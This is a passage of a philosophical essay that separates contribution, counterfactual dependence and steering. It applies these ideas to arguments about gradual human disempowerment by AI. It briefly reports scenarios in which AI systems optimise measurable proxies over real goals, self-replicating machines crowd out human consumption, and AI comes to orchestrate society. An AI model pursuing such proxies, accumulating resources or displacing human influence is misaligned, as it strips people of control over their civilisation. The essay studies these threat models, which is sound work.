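Virtual control is also hard to see. *Rules, Equilibria and Virtual Control* (Hindriks, 2021) explains that Pettit uses the idea to reconcile two theories of institutions, with rules explaining why a regular pattern persists and self-interest explaining why it is resilient. Hindriks questions whether the division is that neat. A baker may make 600 loaves a night out of habit, without thinking about his customers. Someone who watched him in an ordinary month would see only the habit, because his customers' influence would not show until the loaves stopped selling.

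### When people get the opposite of what they want

None of this guarantees that the outcome moves in the direction people want. Suppose 3,000 people commute along one road. Driving takes 20 minutes plus one minute for every 100 cars, and the bus always takes ten minutes longer than driving. At first nobody minds about the time, so they all take the bus and read, and the journey takes 30 minutes. (A few buses add almost nothing to the traffic.)

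Then they start to care about getting home quickly. Each of them saves about ten minutes by driving, whatever the others do. All 3,000 drive, and the journey now takes 50 minutes.

The journey time depends on what the commuters want, but their wish for shorter journeys makes the journeys longer. *Responsiveness* is dependence in the wanted direction. The commuters as a group have the reverse, which we can call *perverse dependence*. Each driver individually has responsiveness, since her own trip is shorter than it would be if she alone went back to the bus. An arms race can work the same way. Two countries that each want to be safer buy missiles because the other has them, and both may end up poorer and in more danger than if they had worried less.

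Ingham's 2015 paper gives a case in which a government follows its citizens' shared principles and still doesn't avoid this. The government can choose a redistributive, a meritocratic or a merely efficient policy, and it must obey every principle that both of its two citizens accept. Among the policies those principles permit, it prefers the efficient one, then the redistributive one. At first both citizens accept fair equality of opportunity, which rules out the merely efficient policy, so the government redistributes. The second citizen objects, because she also believes in a principle of merit that permits only the meritocratic policy.

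She then gives up both merit and equality of opportunity and adopts a principle of John Rawls's that permits only the redistributive policy, which the government is already pursuing. But only the two citizens' shared principle of equal opportunity had kept the government from adopting the merely efficient policy. Because she has given up that principle, the government switches to the merely efficient policy.

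Ingham proves that the problem is general. Suppose there are at least three options, and the government always obeys the principles that everyone accepts. Policy will then in some circumstances shift from one option to another even though nobody has seen a new reason for the change or dropped an old reason against it, unless there is one citizen whose principles the government always obeys, whatever the others think. He finds the ban on these perverse shifts the least compelling of the conflicting requirements. He also suggests that a system that took account of the strength of people's preferences might escape the result.

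With three options, it may not even be clear what the wanted direction is. Ingham (2013), in *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control*, imagines a country at war whose citizens fall into three groups, any two of which make a majority:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | Escalate | End the war | Carry on |
| Doves | End the war | Carry on | Escalate |
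| Centrists | Carry on | Escalate | End the war |

One majority of citizens can prefer ending a war to continuing it, while another prefers escalating it to ending it and a third prefers continuing it to escalating it. Whichever option the government chooses, most citizens would prefer one of the others. Any rule that covers such cases must treat citizens unequally, sometimes override a preference that everyone shares, or sometimes respond perversely to what citizens want.

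It therefore makes little sense to ask whether the war policy matches what the majority wants. We can still ask whether the policy would change if enough citizens changed their rankings, and the answer may well be yes. Ingham goes further in *Rule by Multiple Majorities*, arguing that several overlapping majorities can all control their leaders at the same time.

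## What does it take for someone to steer an outcome?

The overlapping majorities that Ingham describes can make policy depend on what they want without agreeing on any plan, but steering requires more than that. In the imaginary town, the wartime food office steered the bread supply because it had a goal of 5,000 loaves, could roughly track the supply from its flour counts, could make a bakery comply, and lasted long enough to keep pursuing the same goal. If any one of these had been missing, the total could have reached 5,000 only by luck.

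### Causes that control nothing

In *Elbow Room* (1984), a book about free will, the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that A controls B if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants. A child controls a model aeroplane by radio as long as she can make it climb or turn as she likes. If it flies out of range, she loses control, even though her earlier commands are among the causes of where it comes down.

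Some people fear that if the past causes everything we do, then it also controls us. Dennett replied that the past can't control us because it can't monitor what we do and correct it. He compared the past to NASA engineers whose spacecraft has drifted out of reach. Sunlight reflected from the Earth still falls on the craft, so the Earth still affects it, but the engineers can't control it without feedback. For the same reason, competitive pressure may have spread farming without steering anything.

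Dennett's definition is stricter than the one used here in one respect: his controller must be able to produce any of the normal states. If the food office could hold the town to 5,000 loaves but lacked the ovens to raise the total to 9,000, it would not meet his definition. It would still steer in the sense used here, as long as it wanted 5,000.

Pettit distinguishes influence from control in *On the People's Terms*. A man who stands in a road junction waving his arms influences the traffic, since drivers brake and swerve. A police officer who does the same imposes a pattern on the traffic and so controls it. In the chapter *Democratic control*, Pettit (2013) says that citizens control a state only if their influence pushes it in a direction they find acceptable. This kind of control still falls short of steering. For example, voters who throw out one government after another for raising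 the price of bread may keep bread cheap for decades without ever meeting, setting a price or appointing anyone to watch it.

### Enough responses, and knowing which to use

The British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby worked out a minimum that any regulator must meet. If it responds in the same way to two different disturbances, the result will be two different outcomes, so blocking every disturbance takes at least as many responses as there are disturbances. Ashby's slogan was that "only variety can destroy variety". *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a page of the online encyclopedia Principia Cybernetica Web, gives the general form:

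*V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K*

Here V is variety, which we can measure as the logarithm of the number of possibilities. E stands for the outcomes the regulator cares about, D for the disturbances and R for the regulator's responses. K is the variety that passive buffers absorb before it reaches the outcome.

Suppose eight kinds of trouble can upset the town's bread, and each would lead to a different total if the food office always did the same thing. In bits (logarithms to base 2), V(D) is 3. If the office has only two responses, such as releasing flour from a reserve or holding it back, V(R) is 1. At least 3 − 1 = 2 bits of variation remain, so the total can still take at least four values. Stocks of flour in every bakery might absorb one more bit, reducing that minimum to two. The office would need eight responses to hold the total at one value without those stocks, or four with them.

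Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Knowledge* adds that, besides having enough responses, a controller must know which one fits each disturbance. If the food office mistakes hoarding for a poor harvest and cuts the ration, people may hoard more.

Under Ashby's law, the number of responses needed to steer something depends on how exact the goal is, so the law doesn't rule out steering something as complicated as an economy. An office that accepts any total between 4,000 and 6,000 can ignore many disturbances. It can also leave most of the adjusting to the bakers, who deal with burst pipes and sick apprentices without reporting them.

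### When a group can hold a goal

Christian List and Philip Pettit ask in *Group Agency* (2011) when a group counts as an agent in its own right. Their answer is that it must form something like beliefs about the world and something like goals, and act on the goals in the light of the beliefs. A crowd at a bus stop doesn't do this. More surprisingly, a committee that votes on everything may not manage it either. Imagine that three people run the food office and decide each question by majority:

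| | Is the harvest poor? | If it is poor, must we ration? | Should we ration? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Boris | Yes | No | No |
| Chen | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The committee's views are inconsistent even though each member's are consistent. Majorities accept that the harvest is poor and that a poor harvest means rationing, but a majority votes against rationing. List and Pettit proved that this problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can guarantee complete and consistent group views if it accepts every combination of consistent individual views, treats all members alike, and decides every question by the same rule from the members' answers to that question alone.

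A group can avoid this contradiction by giving up one of these requirements. The committee could let its answers to the first two questions settle the third, and so ration even though two of its three members oppose rationing. Or it could take a trial vote, notice the contradiction and discuss the questions again. Either way, somebody has to keep track of what the group has already decided. Companies, courts and ministries often do this. The town's households have no such procedure, and neither does humanity, so it makes little sense to say that either holds a goal over time.

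### Luhmann and Scharpf on whether politics can steer

Governments have goals, but whether they can steer an economy is a separate question. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann and the political scientist Fritz Scharpf gave opposing lectures on that question at a 1988 congress in Darmstadt and published them in 1989.

Luhmann divided modern society into systems, each with its own basic distinction, such as paying or not paying in the economy, legal or illegal in law, and government or opposition in politics. Mayntz and Scharpf (2005) explain in *Politische Steuerung* that he thought anything one system does reaches another only as an "irritation", to which the other reacts in its own terms. A law against pollution changes what pays, but it doesn't make protecting rivers an economic goal. Mölders (2021) describes in *Irritation Design* how a firm might then gain customers by presenting itself as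 green. Luhmann stressed that such a law might also bankrupt firms.

Luhmann concluded that politics can steer only itself. It has enormous effects on the rest of society, but he held that those effects are not steering and that nobody can steer them. Römhildt (2014), in *(Ent-)Politisierung als Erklärungsmuster*, sets out a further argument about time. For Luhmann, steering means reducing a difference between how things are and how they should be. But billions of causal processes run at once, and people react to a policy as soon as they hear of it. For example, if a government announces a tax on petrol cars from January, buyers may rush to buy them in December.

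Scharpf answers Luhmann with examples in a lecture reprinted in Hepp and Schmidt's (2017) *Auf der Suche nach der Problemlösungsfähigkeit der Politik*. Oil companies protested but sold unleaded petrol when environmental policy required it. Schools brought in the "new mathematics" after political intervention and later dropped it. Scharpf thought that if Luhmann were right, it would be astonishing how much works tolerably well.

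He traced the mistake to Luhmann's decision to leave people and organisations out of the theory. Organisations have to cope with several systems at once, which is why companies have legal departments and large research bodies have a commercial director as well as a scientific one. Politicians don't need to speculate in currencies to guess how speculators will react to a decision. (Scharpf added in brackets: who says that they don't speculate?)

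Scharpf agreed that no single actor could steer against the rest of the world. He argued that if political steering happens at all, several organisations do it together, each with some of the means and taking the others into account. Game theory can often predict what they will do. From this he went further and concluded that people who foresee a bad joint result and go ahead have accepted it and, in a legal sense, willed it.

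People can foresee an outcome they contribute to without steering it. Two factory owners may each keep polluting a river because the other does, and both may foresee that it will become filthy. Neither has a filthy river as a goal, and if the water somehow stayed clean, neither would do anything to make it dirty.

Luhmann and Scharpf disagreed less about the rest than it seems. In *Politische Steuerung* (2020), a reprint of his lecture, Luhmann said that certainly no one can steer a society or an economy, but only because the question is badly put. He allowed that people can steer particular differences, though he thought few were suitable. Scharpf granted that failed and abandoned attempts outnumber successes. He wanted to know why some succeed, and suggested that steering is easier where large organisations depend on the state for law and money, and harder where firms compete with rivals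 abroad.

By 2005 Scharpf and Renate Mayntz accepted that national governments could steer their economies less than they could a few decades before. They blamed political decisions, above all the removal of controls on moving capital across borders. They compared a government to the crew of a yacht with an unreliable compass in changing weather, which can't guarantee when it will arrive but can still steer. They have the better argument on this point, because a theory that rules out steering across systems can't explain why some attempts succeed and others fail.

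### Ozone, birth rates and a delayed training run

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is one of the clearest successes in steering an outcome. Governments agreed to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, because they were destroying the ozone layer. The treaty set production limits and dates for meeting them. Countries report what they produce each year, and monitoring stations sample the air. The parties may not trade CFCs with countries outside the treaty, and a fund helps poorer countries pay to replace them. The parties also meet every year and can tighten the schedule. They first planned to halve CFC production by the end of the century, but by 1992 they had decided that rich countries should stop almost entirely by 1996.

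In 2018 the atmospheric chemist Stephen Montzka and his colleagues reported that emissions of one of these chemicals, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although production should have been close to zero. Other scientists traced much of the rise to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and by 2019 emissions had dropped sharply. Many of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, a side effect of the kind Luhmann expected. In 2016 the parties extended the treaty to cover those too.

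No single government could have done this, which fits Scharpf's account. The outcome was also unusually easy to manage, because fairly few companies made CFCs and they could sell substitutes.

Nobody steered the fall in birth rates during industrialisation in this way. Women in England and Wales had nearly five children each on average in the 1870s and about two by the early 1930s. Couples drove the fall throughout by deciding to marry later or avoid another pregnancy, though demographers still argue about how much was due to the cost of schooling, falling child mortality or changing attitudes. Many couples steered the size of their own families, but nobody with a target for the national birth rate had the means to reach it. The Malthusian League, founded in London in 1877, campaigned for smaller families, mostly with pamphlets and lectures. The French government wanted more births and banned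 the promotion of contraception in 1920, but the birth rate stayed low.

Governments can sometimes change birth rates, at least for a while. Romania banned most abortions in 1966, and births nearly doubled the following year. The rate then fell again for much of the next fifteen years as people found ways around the ban. The government had a goal and could count births, but the measures it used to correct the rate kept losing their effect.

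In the November 2026 case, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, announced that it had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes his reasons, which were mainly to allow more time to protect the model against theft and improve its alignment, meaning how closely its aims and behaviour match what its developers intend. Anthropic steered the date of the run because it had a goal for its own schedule and the power to achieve it.

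Amodei also has the larger goal of slowing the rate at which AI becomes more capable, which *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues developers must do. The delay's contribution to that goal is less clear. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a response from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, calls the essay that announced the delay "a step in the right direction, but not far enough". Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued during the delay, which did not bind its rivals, and Amodei says they are rarely more than a few months ahead or behind.

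Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for its own research into better AI. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, test such waits in the AI Futures Project's model of how AI progress might accelerate. A 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126, though both figures depend on the forecasting model's assumptions. The effect is limited because researchers can keep working with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind. The training delay may still have served its main purpose, since six weeks of security work may be worth having even if the frontier barely slows.

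Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which would probably require an international agreement. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately set the pace of progress across the frontier. The signatories share a goal, but no institution yet has both the authority and the means to pursue it across all the companies.

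### Have elites always steered?

Kings, party leaders and bankers have had goals and the means to pursue them. To judge whether such elites have always steered society, even if ordinary people have not, we have to compare the outcomes they aimed at with the ones they got.

Otto von Bismarck wanted to stop the rise of socialism in Germany. He banned socialist organisations in 1878 and, from 1883, introduced insurance against sickness, accidents and old age, partly to win workers over to the state. The insurance outlived the empire, but the socialists' share of the vote rose from about 6 per cent in 1881 to almost 20 per cent in 1890, the year he left office.

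Western governments had more success after the Second World War. According to Mayntz and Scharpf, these governments steered the revival of world trade effectively for decades through fixed exchange rates, emergency loans and gradual tariff cuts. Later governments removed many of the remaining controls in the hope of growth and innovation. They got the open markets they wanted but lost power over their own economies. Mayntz and Scharpf allow that these later governments may have misjudged the consequences.

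The claim that elites steer outcomes is most convincing when their goal is to stay in power. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948, watching for rivals and removing them, so it has steered who governs the country for three generations. It is much less plausible that the family steered the country into the famine of the 1990s.

Elites also obstruct one another. When landowners wanted high tariffs on grain and manufacturers wanted low ones, the result could be a tariff that neither had aimed for. A group can also benefit from an outcome without having steered it, as Dowding's lucky capitalists do.

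To show that an elite steered the overall course of a society, a historian would need evidence that the group held a goal for that course over time, noticed when events departed from it, and brought them back. The Montreal Protocol has left this kind of record in its targets, measurements and amendments. The records of industrialisation show many people steering a mill, a railway or a tax, but nobody has found a comparable plan for society as a whole. A group with only virtual control would leave fewer traces, because it acts only when things go wrong, but two centuries of wars, slumps and revolutions would have given it many occasions to act.

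## Can people lose the first two kinds of influence if nobody ever steered?

Yes, they can. Even if no elite ever had a plan for society as a whole, people may have contributed to its course, and that course may have depended on what they wanted. Neither kind of influence requires anyone to steer, so people can lose both without anyone losing or gaining the power to steer.

Suppose forty villagers cross a meadow to the station every morning and wear a path into the grass. The path would run somewhere else if they wanted to go somewhere else, but nobody planned it. Then wool prices rise, and several farmers each put more sheep on the meadow. Two thousand sheep now cross it every day to drink, and the path slowly shifts towards the stream. The villagers get tired of wet shoes and take the road instead. They no longer help to make the path, and it would stay by the stream even if all forty still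 wanted to walk straight to the station. They have lost both kinds of influence, although no farmer ever had a goal for the path.

Writers disagree about whether humanity as a whole ever steered. Do the Math's *The Ride of Our Lives* (2022) compares the human path to an amusement park ride with an ornamental steering wheel, and argues that "we've never really been in the driver's seat" for the decisions that mattered most. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) says that humanity has largely been in the driver's seat throughout its history. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals that are not foregone conclusions and reliably achieve them.

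Yet they also say that humanity has no central authority, explicit objectives or designed control loop, and that its goals emerge from billions of people and countless institutions. They count the ban on CFCs as a working control loop for humanity, and that was steering. But goals that emerge from what billions of people do are better described as a case of counterfactual dependence. Do the Math could therefore be right about steering, and people could still have a great deal of influence to lose. Chin and colleagues also point out that disruption from AI can cause humans to lose control without any AI gaining it.

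### Which combinations are possible?

For any group of people and any outcome, we can ask whether the group contributes to the outcome, whether the outcome depends on what the group wants, and whether the group steers it. These three yes-or-no questions have eight possible combinations of answers.

| Contribute? | Depends on them? | Steer? | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A baker and his own shop's batch |
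| Yes | Yes | No | The town's households and its total number of loaves |
| Yes | No | No | The bakers under the wartime food office and the total |
| No | Yes | Yes | The retired woman and her garden, in a month when her nephew plants what she likes |
| No | Yes | No | Sen's unconscious patient and her treatment |
| No | No | No | Everyone and tomorrow's sunrise |
| Yes | No | Yes | Impossible |
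| No | No | Yes | Impossible |

If the patient once told her doctors what she would refuse, she contributed to her treatment by telling them. But Pettit allows that people may also act on what they presume someone prefers. If the doctors inferred her wishes from her religion, for example, she did nothing to bring about her treatment, but it still depends on what she wants.

In an example from Chin and colleagues, people want the sun to rise and it reliably does, but they don't control it, because it would rise whatever they did. The outcome perfectly matches what they want, though they have no influence of any kind over it.

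Steering requires dependence, because someone who effectively corrects departures from a goal makes the outcome different from what it would otherwise have been. If the food office hadn't wanted 5,000 loaves, it wouldn't have sent out inspectors, and the town would have baked about 8,000. On a quiet day the office may have nothing to correct, but its goal would still affect the total if something disturbed it.

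But a second office with the same target might be ready to take over if the first lost interest, like the standby machine in Ruth's bakery. The total would then depend on the goals of the two offices together, but not on the first office's goal by itself. The last two rows are impossible only if we count such backups as part of the steerer.

Steering guarantees only that an outcome depends on the steerer's goals, which may have nothing to do with what most people want. The total depends on households as well as the food office if the office sets its target by their weekly vote, but it doesn't depend on the households if the office follows sealed orders from the army. So knowing that someone steers an outcome isn't enough to know whether the public has any influence over it.

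The woman with the garden has virtual control, so she can steer for a month without doing anything. Chin and colleagues call control "an active state" in which someone or something must be performing actions. But they also distinguish the *entity* that sets a goal from the *system* it uses to reach the goal, and the two can be completely separate. If the nephew counts as the woman's system, he is acting on her behalf, and she may be in control by their definition too. She can only steer this way for a time. If her nephew starts planting cabbages and she still does nothing, she is not steering.

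### A market with two kinds of buyer

A small model illustrates how people could gradually lose counterfactual dependence. The model is new, though similar ones exist in the economics literature.

Suppose an economy makes only buildings and electronics. Households do a fraction *a* of all the spending, and they want to put a share *h* of their money into buildings. The rest of the spending comes from machine buyers, meaning AI systems that buy whatever suits their own tasks, without regard to what households want. They put a share *m* of their money into buildings. Prices are constant and producers make whatever sells, so the share of production that goes to buildings, *x*, is an average of the two shares, weighted by who spends how much:

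*x = a·h + (1 − a)·m*

Households want 70% of their money to go into buildings, so *h* is 0.7. The table shows what happens for two values of *m*, and how much *x* changes if households come to want 50% instead.

| Machine buyers want (*m*) | Households' part of spending (*a*) | Buildings' share (*x*) | *x* if households want 0.5 | Fall in *x* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.18 |
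| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.02 |

When households do 90% of the spending and machine buyers want something different, production is close to what households want and follows fairly well when they change their minds. When households do only 10%, production is close to what machine buyers want, and even a large change in what households want barely affects it. In general, *x* changes by *a* times the change in *h*, so *a* itself measures how strongly production depends on households.

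If machine buyers also happen to want 0.7, *x* stays at 0.7 while *a* falls from 0.9 to 0.1. Someone who checked each year whether the economy was making what households wanted would find a perfect match every time, as with the distant factory's bread.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a similar possibility for the whole of civilisation, in which people remain numerous and prosperous and keep their formal authority but permanently lose any real influence over its direction.

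Nothing in the formula stands for a steerer. Each household and each machine buyer does its own shopping, and none has a goal for *x*. That is true at every value of *a* from 0.9 to 0.1. The households lose most of their influence over production even though they never steered it.

### Work and spending can come apart

The formula also says nothing about who does the work. Suppose people do 60% of it at first and machines then take over until people do only 5%. If households still do 90% of the spending, *x* is still 0.65 and still falls by 0.18 when households want less. Their contribution through work has shrunk to a twelfth of what it was, and production depends on them exactly as much as before. (They still contribute by buying things.)

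Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) shows how this might happen. It models an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as the knowledge of how to do all economically valuable work with computers. Once computers can do everything that growth requires, human skill adds to output in the same way as more computing power, and a worker's labour is worth the computing power needed to replace it. If all human skill is worth one unit of computing power, labour earns half of all income when computers supply one unit and 1% when they supply 99. Restrepo assumes that computing power grows without limit, so labour's share of income approaches zero.

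Most income then goes to whoever owns the computers. Restrepo suggests redistributing it through a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and spreading the returns widely. Under either policy, households could in principle still do most of the spending after their work had almost stopped mattering.

The reverse is possible too. Suppose people still do 60% of the work, but a state taxes away nearly all their pay and lets AI systems spend it. Then *a* is 0.1, and production hardly responds to what households want, even though it would collapse if they stopped working.

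Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026) argues that an economy wouldn't break down for lack of customers if households did little of the spending. If AI produces much more, that output generates income, and the economy keeps going even if people dislike how that income is distributed. The post also argues that prices would fall until most people could afford a lot.

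### A smaller share of a bigger economy

A good objection to the model is that households' share of spending can fall without reducing what they can buy. Suppose total spending is 100 coins and households spend 90 of them. If total spending grows to 900 coins and households still spend 90, their share falls from 0.9 to 0.1, but at the same prices they can buy exactly what they bought before.

If households want fewer buildings, they move 18 coins from buildings to electronics in either economy. Spending on buildings falls from 65 coins to 47 in the small economy and from 225 to 207 in the large one. Measured in coins, production depends on households as much as before, and they still fully decide what they buy for themselves. But they have lost influence over the makeup of the whole economy, and it isn't obvious that they should mind.

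Households have more reason to mind if both kinds of buyer need something whose supply can't grow. If land goes to buyers in proportion to their spending, households' share of it falls from nine-tenths to one-tenth, however many coins they have. Restrepo proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI, because people could always set up a zone without AGI and work there as they used to. But he acknowledges that this argument fails if production also needs other finite resources, since the zone would have to compete for them. He still thinks the danger is limited, partly because AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy.

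### Two published relatives

The economist Anton Korinek treats humans and machines symmetrically in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (2018). Both supply work, and both absorb spending to maintain themselves, improve or multiply. Total output is the sum of what humans and machines absorb, so *a* in the two-buyer model corresponds to the human part. Korinek concludes that an economy "of the machines by the machines for the machines" is possible, and that absorbing resources doesn't require consciousness. In his account, the danger to humanity comes from scarce factors that nobody can reproduce, such as land or energy. He suggests guaranteeing people a subsistence income or reserving some property rights for humans.

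Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, prove a more alarming result about a competitive market. In their model, each firm runs a machine whose software determines how its output is split between new machines and goods for people. Efficient software makes just enough machines to replace the old ones and uses the rest of the output for consumer goods. A small coding error could produce software that copies itself slightly faster.

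If buyers could read the software perfectly, the price of these greedy machines would drop, firms would stop using them and they would disappear. Ely and Szentes assume instead that buyers see only a noisy signal of how much a machine produces. A smaller error gives the machine less advantage in spreading but is harder for buyers to notice. Ely and Szentes show that as errors shrink, detection weakens much faster than the advantage, so small enough errors always spread unless the signal is perfect. In the only stable equilibrium, machines make only machines and people consume nothing.

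Nobody steers this economy. Firms seek profit, consumers want more goods, and the greedy machines have no plan. Consumers own the firms and the electricity supply, but this doesn't help them. So the influence that ownership gives people may be less safe than it looks in the two-buyer model, where households that keep their share of the spending keep their influence. However, Ely and Szentes ask only what market forces can achieve by themselves. A government that inspected machines or banned the greedy ones would be steering, and they don't prove that it would fail.

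### What the two-buyer model leaves out

The model assumes that every purchase clearly belongs either to a household or to a machine buyer. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) considers AI systems that shop on people's behalf and get their preferences slightly wrong. In a large market, independent errors that average out to zero don't distort prices, but a shared bias would. If every shopping agent spends ten points less on buildings than its household wants, however much that is, the match gets worse. But *x* still falls by 0.18 when households want less, because the agents pass the change on. An agent that didn't pass the change on would in effect be a machine buyer spending a household's money.

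The model also treats preferences as fixed until we change them by hand, whereas AI may change them. Chin and colleagues cite a field experiment by Gauthier and colleagues on about 5,000 users of the social network X. Switching on the algorithmic feed shifted users towards more conservative political views, and the shift lasted after they went back to a chronological feed. If a similar effect moved households from wanting 0.7 to wanting 0.2, the match would be perfect and *a* would be as high as ever, but households would have adopted the preference the machine buyers already had.

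The model also leaves out politics. Households that do a tenth of the spending could still vote for a law that reserves land for homes, and *x* would then depend on them through the law. The model leaves out strategic behaviour too, so households can't organise a boycott and machine buyers can't buy up a supplier to shut others out.

In the model, a fall in *a* need not be permanent, because raising *a* again restores everything. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have also lost every realistic means of regaining influence. After all, people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the rules or take back the authority.

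Finally, the model doesn't explain why *a* would fall. Korinek mentions that machines might accumulate resources by being more productive or more patient than people. A more familiar reason is that most households get their money from work.

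## Which kind of influence do gradual-disempowerment arguments need?

If AI takes over people's work and their wages shrink, households do less of the spending, and production depends less on what they want. Kulveit and colleagues make similar claims about the economy, culture and the state. But their description of what people would lose could refer to any of the three kinds of influence, or to a match between outcomes and what people want, so an objection to one of these readings may not apply to the others.

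### What the words refer to

Kulveit and colleagues begin by claiming that societal systems are "fairly aligned", meaning that they broadly "produce outcomes that satisfy human preferences". This is a claim about whether outcomes match preferences, and they add in a footnote that the systems need not be just or satisfy people completely. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions how they established even this modest claim, and whether putting up with an institution shows that people are satisfied with it. People may put up with an institution because they can't change it.

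When institutions rely on human labour and thought, humans have influence in the sense of causal contribution. When people end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", a phrase that Chin and colleagues quote from the paper, outcomes no longer depend counterfactually on what those people do. But "a gradual loss of control of our own civilization" sounds like the end of steering, which the paper also mentions explicitly in the phrase "proactively steer the course".

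The writers themselves give reasons to read the language of steering loosely. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that the paper "doesn't really talk about human versus AI control" and is about whether institutions serve people. In November 2024, two months before the paper on gradual disempowerment, its co-writer Raymond Douglas (as Raymond D) and Cotton-Barratt wrote that people "cannot coordinate well enough to fully choose the path before us". They doubted that anyone in the 1870s had hoped for a world of nuclear weapons, social media and climate change. Given these views, Douglas can hardly have thought that humanity was firmly in control of its course.

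### The argument in seven steps

With the kinds of influence kept apart, the argument runs like this:

1. Economies, cultures and states now give people roughly what they want. (Match.)
2. They do so largely because what they produce changes when people want something else. (Dependence explains the match.)
3. It changes mainly because these institutions need people's work, thought and cooperation, which people can withhold. (Contribution gives people leverage, and leverage produces dependence.)
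4. AI will do more and more of this work, because anyone who keeps people in the job loses ground to rivals who don't. (Contribution falls.)
5. What the institutions produce will therefore change less and less when people want something else. (Dependence falls.)
6. Once it hardly changes, little keeps it near what people want, and competition pulls it towards growth for its own sake. (Match fails.)
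7. By then, people will lack the influence they would need to get their influence back. (The loss of dependence becomes permanent.)

Voting and consumer choice belong in step 2, but in the argument they depend on step 3, because consumers mostly spend wages and a government that doesn't need its voters has less reason to listen to them.

The central inference needs dependence, with contribution as its supposed cause. If steering replaced dependence in step 2, the argument would start from the claim that people get roughly what they want because someone steers society there, which the critics deny and the argument doesn't need. With contribution alone, the argument would show only that people do less work, and nothing would follow about what they get. In the two-buyer model, machines could do 95% of the work while production still followed households that did 90% of the spending. Match alone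 isn't enough either, because a good fit today is no reason to expect one tomorrow. The distant factory's 8,000 loaves suited the town only until tastes changed. Whether contribution causes dependence is an empirical question, and if it doesn't, step 5 doesn't follow.

Contribution may secure some match directly, because being needed may give people influence over the things that keep them working, though little over anything else. A carter feeds his horse well because he needs it to pull. If the horse stopped eating its oats and grew weak, he would try hay, so its diet depends on what it wants, at least where this affects the pulling. But the horse has no say in where the cart goes, and if it would prefer to live on a hill, that changes nothing. Similarly, North Korea's government doesn't have to let its farmers and soldiers choose the government, but, as Duvenaud points out, even it has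 to feed them.

Duvenaud also cares less about who is in charge than about whether people are still needed. He said he wouldn't be very scared of a government of machines if people were still indispensable in some important roles, but a government of humans would scare him much more if people were dispensable in every role. This suggests that losing steering is not his main worry.

### Earlier and later versions

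The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave an early version of the argument in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019). He started from something like steering, since he thought that people strongly influence society's course by discussing the future they want. He expected that influence to weaken as AI got better at reaching goals that are easy to measure. A city that wants less crime, for example, might only get fewer reported crimes. People would eventually lose any real ability to influence where society goes, which is a loss of counterfactual dependence as well as steering.

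In 2023, Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell described a "production web" that nobody steers at any stage. Companies adopt AI managers, the most automated companies grow fastest, and these come to trade mainly with one another. They gradually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water. People first lose their jobs there and then lose the ability to stop the companies. The lack of steering makes the story close to the seven steps, but Critch and Russell say less about why institutions served people beforehand.

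According to Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, Krook (2025) expects AI systems to end up orchestrating society without people challenging them. In this version of the argument, AI systems gain the power to steer. The version by Kulveit and colleagues doesn't require that, and could end with neither humans nor machines steering.

In *Will AI make us obsolete?*, Duvenaud (2025) shortened the argument for newspaper readers and left out a step. He warned that "we could lose control of civilisation" by becoming obsolete. Becoming obsolete means no longer contributing, while losing control seems to mean no longer steering. The missing step is the claim, which he made at more length to 80,000 Hours, that governments treat people well because they need them.

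Some of the 2026 versions describe a different route to disempowerment. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, considers teams of people and AI whose output doesn't reflect the values that people working without AI would have expressed. If such teams outcompete people working without AI, a growing share of important work could drift from human values while people still do some of it. Dependence would then fall before contribution did, so counting the people still in work wouldn't reveal the decline.

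*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) is mainly about step 7. Institutions start to see human deliberation as slow and expensive, so they hand more decisions to AI. People who no longer deliberate get out of practice, and eventually they can't contest a decision even if they notice that it is wrong. Contribution matters here because it maintains people's skills, whether or not anyone needs the work.

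*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* separates how much influence people have from whether they can keep or recover it. *H* is people's effective influence at a given time, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Q* is the probability that they avoid losing it for good, given some hazardous process. If *H* is low and *Q* is high, people have little influence now but will probably get it back. The paper defines meaningful influence as the practical ability, through suitable institutions, to shape the goals that matter, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements under which AI operates. People can have this ability without supervising everything, but it requires more than outcomes that depend on what they do. A town's households can change its bread supply by switching to rice, but they have no institution through which to revise the arrangements behind it. By this standard, people may already have less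 influence than Kulveit and colleagues suppose, and so less to lose.

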